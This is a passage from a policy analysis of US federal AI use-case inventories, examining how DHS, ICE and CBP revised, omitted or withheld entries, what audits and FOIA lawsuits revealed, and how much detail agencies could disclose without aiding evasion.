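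ICE's public account of the tool changed between the 2024 inventory and the January 2026 list. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two entries and found several revisions that DHS had not explained. Shah's *Five Findings* had criticized the earlier entry because it indicated that neither the person scored nor their attorney would be notified.

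| Topic | 2024 inventory | January 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Response to the risks | Error analysis and performance monitoring | Officers treat the score as one of many factors |
| Demographic inputs | Country of origin among them | Sex or gender, and age |
| Contesting a score | Fallback and escalation process in place | Appeal precluded |
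| Notice to the person | None | OMB no longer asks |

Some of these differences may be less serious than they look. ICE might have removed country of origin from the model, a substantial change, or it might have corrected the description. Das and colleagues read the new appeal answer as meaning that the law rules out an appeal, but the menu option ICE chose covers "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance", and ICE might be able to fix an operational limitation. OMB had also changed the question from one about a "fallback and escalation process" in 2024 to one about an appeal process. Even so, someone who read only the newer entry would not know that DHS had ever reported a way to contest the score.

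DHS gave no reason for retiring the tool. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The January entry already reported testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and operator training as complete, so unfinished paperwork is an unlikely cause. ICE had not finished the testing or impact assessment for the resume tool in January, so the deadline is a more plausible explanation for that tool. Retirement puts the record at risk, because OMB requires a retired use to appear in only one more annual inventory.

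### Tracing changes across the federal government

Das and colleagues examined whether this kind of rewriting was common, using OMB's combined files for 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last of which includes DHS's January 2026 list. The files grew from 710 entries to 3,611, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. The questions OMB dropped after 2024 included whether the AI could act without direct human involvement and whether people could opt out.

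The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same use. OMB's combined 2024 file had no ID numbers, so they began by linking entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles. For the rest, a program scored possible pairs by the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, with most of the weight on the title, and proposed the best set of one-to-one matches. The first author then reviewed the more likely pairs by hand and rejected, for instance, the program's match between a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and a "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

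This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, 170 of them from the manual review. About 38% of the 2024 entries had no match. Some of those uses had presumably ended, but agencies had probably renamed or merged others. If agencies also tended to rewrite the entries they renamed, the study understates how much changed.

Agencies labeled 272 of the matched uses rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. A year later, they labeled 228 of these high-impact and moved the other 44 (16%) out of the top category. They classified 16 of the 44 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", which requires a written justification, and 28 as "not high-impact", which does not. Eighteen of the 28 had no justification. Many of the required justifications were generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition, for all 32 of its "determined not" entries. One of these entries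 was LexisNexis Accurint, whose output the department described identically in both years.

OMB had revised the definitions in the meantime, and 13 matched uses that previously had neither of the old labels became high-impact, so the 44 changes do not show that agencies were evading the rules. But unless an agency gives specific reasons for a change, outsiders cannot tell whether it was justified or merely convenient.

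These totals cover the whole government, so they don't measure DHS's conduct. DHS accounts for a large share of the "determined not" labels, with 49 in its January list compared with 110 in the combined federal file. Its reasons were often more specific than Justice's. CBP, for example, cleared a face-matching tool for airline check-in because travelers can choose whether to use it. In another entry, DHS limits a tool's results to investigative leads but doesn't explain how analysts weigh a match. Across the government, 109 of the 110 entries had some justification, so CBP's later failure to give one for its traveler identity tool is unusual.

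DHS also compared well on operator training. Only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses across the government had established training, and most of those were at DHS and the Social Security Administration. Justice reported all of its training as in progress, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. Veterans Affairs also accounted for 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact entries with nothing about potential impacts. But it filled in its safeguard fields in April, months before DHS's update, so DHS's lead over it may have been brief. The entries don't describe what operators learn or when they should override the AI.

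Das and colleagues call the overall pattern "palimpsestic accountability", after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over, leaving traces of the older text. Their first remedy is to preserve the inventory's history. Each use would have a permanent public identifier, and links would connect the entries if an agency renamed, merged or split it. Old answers would stay visible, and a log would record changes to the entries and to OMB's questions.

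DHS already does part of this. Readers can follow Hurricane Score as DHS-2408 because DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) uses permanent ID numbers. The department also keeps its 2022 to 2024 inventories in an online library, according to the *Glossary* of a searchable copy of the list. OMB's guidance is weaker because it lets agencies remove the ID column from their public files. Even with an archive, readers without a change log still have to compare hundreds of rows themselves, as FedScoop did in July.

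The second proposal is to require a reason for every move into or out of the top category. The entry would give the old and new labels, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. This would close the gap that let 18 uses drop to "not high-impact" without explanation. It should take little extra work, since someone has to decide on the label anyway. The rule would also have to cover changes of stage to address cases like ICE's license plate tool, which lost its safeguard answers but kept its high-impact label.

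Das and colleagues also recommend that public files distinguish an unanswered question from one that no longer applies, one awaiting an update and one that the law allows an agency to withhold. At present all four can look like the same empty cell. Their last recommendation is that agencies report when a person reviews a system's output, what evidence and how much time the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer can reject the output. For Hurricane Score, this would have added some detail to the assurance that officers treated the number as one factor among many.

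## Uses left off the list and the argument for secrecy

Readers can compare a rewritten entry with its older version, but a use DHS never listed has no entry to compare, so evidence of omissions comes from auditors, leaks and lawsuits over government records.

### The inspector general's audit

On January 30, 2025, the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, released an audit of how DHS governs its use of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. EconoTimes reported that the auditors found 66 AI uses that DHS tracked internally but had kept off the public list without a formal justification. One was ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov. DHS documented another 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

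Some of the 66 may have qualified for the exception for sensitive uses despite the lack of a formal justification, and officials may not have written the reason down. But Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the auditors' finding that DHS and its components lacked "a formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" for the inventory. Without such a process, DHS would have had trouble telling whether an omission was deliberate or a clerical error.

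The 66 uses probably overlap with those GAO found missing from DHS's 2022 list. The inspector general noted that DHS's use of AI grew from 2022 to 2023, which suggests the auditors were looking at the lists from those years. If so, DHS may have added many of the 66 to its December 2024 list. The figure is good evidence of how DHS ran the early inventories but a poor estimate of how many uses are missing now.

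Auditors identified 20 areas for improvement, and DHS officials agreed with them, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). OMB has since made one of the failures easier to repeat. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to justify each use they withheld, and the form asked for the reason. The 2025 form asks whether the agency should withhold a use but no longer asks why. DHS could therefore complete the form and leave a use off the public list without recording a reason.

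### The FOIA records on ICE and CBP

More evidence came from a lawsuit against DHS by three immigration groups, Pangea Legal Services, Mijente and Just Futures Law. Law360's docket for *Pangea Legal Services et al v. USCIS et al* (2024) is dated October 3, 2024. The groups had already made several FOIA requests for records on the department's AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Immigrant Groups Sue DHS for Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*.

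Mackler reports that records from this litigation show ICE operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. These two numbers probably come from different dates. The public inventory in May 2024 was still the 2023 edition, which listed 39 uses across all the immigration agencies, according to Immigration Impact, the American Immigration Council's website. If 23 of those had belonged to ICE, only 16 would have been left for CBP and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The figure of 23 matches the council's count of active ICE uses in the updated 2024 inventory, which DHS released in April 2025. Mackler also compares older records with a later public page for CBP.

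| Agency | FOIA records | 2024 inventory, all entries | 2024 inventory, active uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | About 42 | 27 | 23 |
| CBP | About 75, of which 62 active | 75 | 59 |

CBP's figures match almost exactly, but ICE's differ by 15 if the 42 tools include inactive ones, or by 19 if all 42 were active. The gap may be innocent, since ICE may have retired some tools during 2024, and DHS merged some entries and removed others that it decided were not AI. But ICE may also have added tools after May 2024, in which case more than 19 of the older ones could be missing. Finding out would require matching the tools by name, which the groups that obtained the records could do.

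DHS looks worse when the comparison uses the right date. In May 2024 the public could see 39 uses at the immigration agencies, while the FOIA records list about 117 at ICE and CBP alone. Part of that gap reflects OMB's broader reporting rules for the 2024 list, but the inspector general found 66 unexplained omissions, which suggests that the rules were not the whole reason. Counting methods also vary widely. GAO counted 41 DHS uses for 2023, while DHS counted 67.

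The December 2024 list therefore closed most of the gap at CBP but left an unexplained gap at ICE. Even by Mackler's own figures, the inventory covered more than half of ICE's tools and nearly all of CBP's active ones, which does not fit her broader claim that agencies disclose "only a small fraction" of their AI tools.

The lawsuits have also produced details that the inventory was not designed to include. In 2022, DHS listed a tool called Asylum Text Analytics, describing it as a way to find plagiarism in asylum applications. The advocacy group Refugees International requested records about the tool that December and sued about two years later, according to the group's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*. Mackler describes FOIA records showing that USCIS expanded the tool nationally before officials had approved its privacy impact assessment. USCIS did not tell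 applicants when the software flagged their cases, and officers needed special authorization to raise its findings in an interview.

In this case, outsiders learned the name of a tool from the inventory and had a right under FOIA to sue for the rest. Suing is slow, and other requests are still in court. 404 Media reported on one by Just Futures Law for unredacted communications between ICE and Palantir. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *ICE and CBP Surveillance Tech FOIA* (2025) describes another suit, which seeks records on contracts with Cellebrite, which sells software for extracting data from phones, and Paragon, which sells spyware.

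### What an evader could learn

The argument for secrecy is strongest when the adversary is an organized group. A smuggling network can send many people or packages past the same checkpoint, see which ones get through and adjust. Details about how a detection tool works reduce the number of attempts the network needs. Suspects who learn that investigators can search a certain kind of data may delete it before anyone gets a warrant. Hackers can look up known flaws in a product once they know an agency uses it. Vendors may also be reluctant to sell to an agency that will publish their trade secrets.

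The argument for secrecy is also harder to dismiss because a reader can combine details that are harmless separately, such as a vendor's name from the inventory, a contract from a procurement database and a manual from the vendor's website. An agency also cannot undo publication, whereas it can always release a withheld entry the next year.

FOIA already recognizes most of these concerns. It lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques if disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law, and it protects trade secrets. OMB cites FOIA's exemptions as examples of valid grounds for leaving a use off the public inventory. But its guidance requires agencies to withhold only the details they cannot release and to publish the other fields. Agencies may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency, error or violations of law. The practical question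 is therefore which details would help someone evade the agency.

| Detail | On OMB's 2025 form? | Value to someone avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Very little |
| Purpose | Yes | Suggests what behavior to change |
| Vendor | Yes | Identifies a product to study or attack |
| Error rate | No | Depends on the type of error and how finely the agency breaks it down |
| Matching threshold | No | Allows private tests of disguises, for someone who has the same software |

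A tool's purpose can be sensitive when its targets don't expect it and can easily change what it measures. For example, someone who sells the same false story to many asylum applicants could respond to the 2022 entry for Asylum Text Analytics by rewording each copy. DHS published the purpose anyway, presumably because it judged the risk acceptable. The risk is much lower for surveillance towers, which people can see, and for face matching, because people can't easily change their faces.

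The sensitivity of a vendor's name also depends on the tool. Knowing that NEC supplies Mobile Fortify gives little help to a person whom an agent is already photographing on the street. Knowing who makes an agency's phone-extraction software could help more, because a careful suspect might choose a phone that the software handles badly. For most tools, an agency could name the vendor and still avoid much of the security risk by withholding the software version and configuration.

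The risk of publishing an error rate depends on how detailed it is and whom the error harms. If a face-matching system misses 5% of the people it should recognize, a smuggler who learns this still doesn't know how to be among the 5%. A breakdown by lighting, camera angle or face covering would be far more useful to the smuggler, and a table of the objects that a body scanner tends to miss would amount to instructions for evading it. False matches mostly harm people who were not trying to evade anyone. An overall false match rate for Mobile Fortify would do little to help someone avoid a correct match.

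The matching threshold is the best candidate for secrecy. Face-matching software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and the system returns only the pairs that score above the threshold. A person who had the same software and knew the threshold could photograph themselves in different glasses or makeup until the score fell below it. The threshold means little without the software, since vendors use different scales.

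The strongest argument for secrecy concerns the threshold, which OMB does not ask agencies to publish. Most of what the form does request would help an evader far less. This makes it hard to defend omitting a whole entry in the typical case, though there are exceptions, such as a covert tool whose existence is secret. It is also hard to defend CBP's use of one paragraph about possible sensitivity for several different tools, instead of describing their risks.

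### Why a lack of reported harm would prove little

Even if no published entry had ever harmed an operation, that would not show that DHS could safely publish the rest. Components flagged sensitive uses before the public lists came out, so the early entries were mostly ones officials already thought were safe. Judging the withheld uses by those entries would be like judging a medicine's danger from patients whose doctors had first screened out everyone likely to react badly.

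Leaks make it hard to tell whether listing a tool does harm. Reporters had described Mobile Fortify and ELITE before DHS listed them, so anyone determined to evade those tools could have started earlier. If the entries then caused no visible damage, the damage may already have happened, or disclosure may have been harmless. Harm is also difficult to observe, because an agency rarely learns why it failed to catch someone.

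The uses that DHS once withheld as sensitive and then published in December 2024 would make a better test. Officials had expected disclosing them to be risky, so these uses largely avoid the selection problem. DHS could compare how well each tool worked before and after publication, using similar tools that were already public as a control. If the results were too sensitive to release, DHS could give them to an auditor. The comparison would be rough because enforcement changed greatly in 2025, but it could detect a sharp fall in a tool's performance.

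### How the Justice and Defense departments handle secrecy

The Justice Department faces many of the same risks as DHS, since it includes the FBI. According to its *AI Inventory*, the department applied the FOIA standard to sensitive information in its 2024 list and "erred toward partial release rather than full withholding". That list had 241 entries, about 16 times as many as in 2023. Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the department repeated the approach in its 2025 inventory and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50, including 27 for law enforcement.

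The Justice Department, which investigates terrorism and organized crime, can therefore publish hundreds of entries under a fairly clear rule, but the rule does not guarantee that the entries are useful. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained of "a level of ambiguity" in the department's descriptions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. He found it extremely difficult to tell how good the tools were or who was auditing them. Even when partial release produces only a vague entry, that is better than no entry because it gives people something to ask about.

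The Defense Department has much more room for secrecy. OMB's 2024 guidance excused it from listing individual uses but required it to report totals publicly. The 2025 guidance exempts it from the inventory and includes no requirement to report totals. The department must still report waivers of the minimum practices to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of each one. The public can therefore learn that the military has waived a safeguard for an AI system but has no list of the other systems it uses.

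Some DHS tools, particularly those that defend computer networks against foreign governments, resemble military ones. But the inventory rules already exclude national security systems at any agency. Most of the disputed DHS tools affect travelers, immigrants and US residents, who may need to know about a system to challenge a decision. For those tools, the Justice Department is a closer comparison than the military.

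### Proposals for outside review

Mackler objects mainly that DHS decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to disclose. She proposes independent audits, stronger disclosure and human review. According to EconoTimes, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue that the entries DHS does publish lack the detail people need to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. Having an auditor read the withheld entries would address Mackler's concern, but it would not by itself give the public the detail that Levinson-Waldman and Stafford say is missing.

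Under Mackler's disclosure proposal, agencies would tell people when AI contributed to a decision about them and let them challenge it. But a notice could tip off the subject of an investigation or teach fraudsters what triggers an alert. In asylum cases, USCIS could avoid much of this risk by giving notice when it confronts the applicant with the evidence, and by showing the matching passages without explaining how the software scores them. A suspect in an open criminal case would reasonably have to wait longer for notice.

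She also wants agencies to suspend any system that lacks a completed and public privacy impact assessment, and argues that this would only require them to follow the E-Government Act of 2002. She is right that agencies must complete the assessment where the act applies, but less clearly right about publication, which the act requires only "if practicable" and allows agencies to limit for security reasons. A strict publication rule would probably need new legislation. With or without a publication requirement, her proposal would leave open who decides whether an assessment is adequate, which was the problem with Mobile Fortify.

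Mackler asks for documented standards for human review and accountability when staff fail to meet them. She points to ICE's plan to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media, and to its access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. The contractors would need to read only the posts the software passes to them, so the relevant numbers are how many posts they receive and how long they spend on each. An auditor could check both without publishing any search terms.

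Independent auditors could do the same for withheld entries. Agencies already send OMB inventories that mark which uses to withhold from the public, so a central list largely exists. GAO would be a more natural auditor than OMB, because it works for Congress and has audited the inventory before, while OMB is part of the White House and not independent of the administration's agencies. GAO's staff could sample the withheld uses, compare the reason for each with FOIA's exemptions and publish how many passed. Judges do something similar in FOIA cases, where they can inspect disputed records in private.

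Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, as DHS might object, but a few auditors would add little risk if they work under the same security rules as the officials who already see the list. The more serious weakness is that GAO can recommend publication but cannot order it, and the recommendations from its 2024 audit remain open. Congress could set a deadline after which an agency must publish the entry or defend withholding it in court.

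The new waiver power that Wilkinson reported in October 2026 makes purely internal safeguards look less dependable. Some advocates want more than audits. According to Just Futures Law's *Reining in AI Surveillance*, the group and 105 other organizations asked OMB to end DHS programs that broke the rules and to deny exemptions that would let DHS withhold information about surveillance, detention and deportation. Taken literally, a ban on withholding would also require DHS to disclose the few details, such as matching thresholds, that help people evade detection.

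OMB could make a smaller change without Congress by restoring the public totals and the written reasons it required in 2024. If agencies broke the totals down by component and type of reason, the public would know whether ICE was withholding two uses or 40, but smugglers would not learn from the totals what the tools do.
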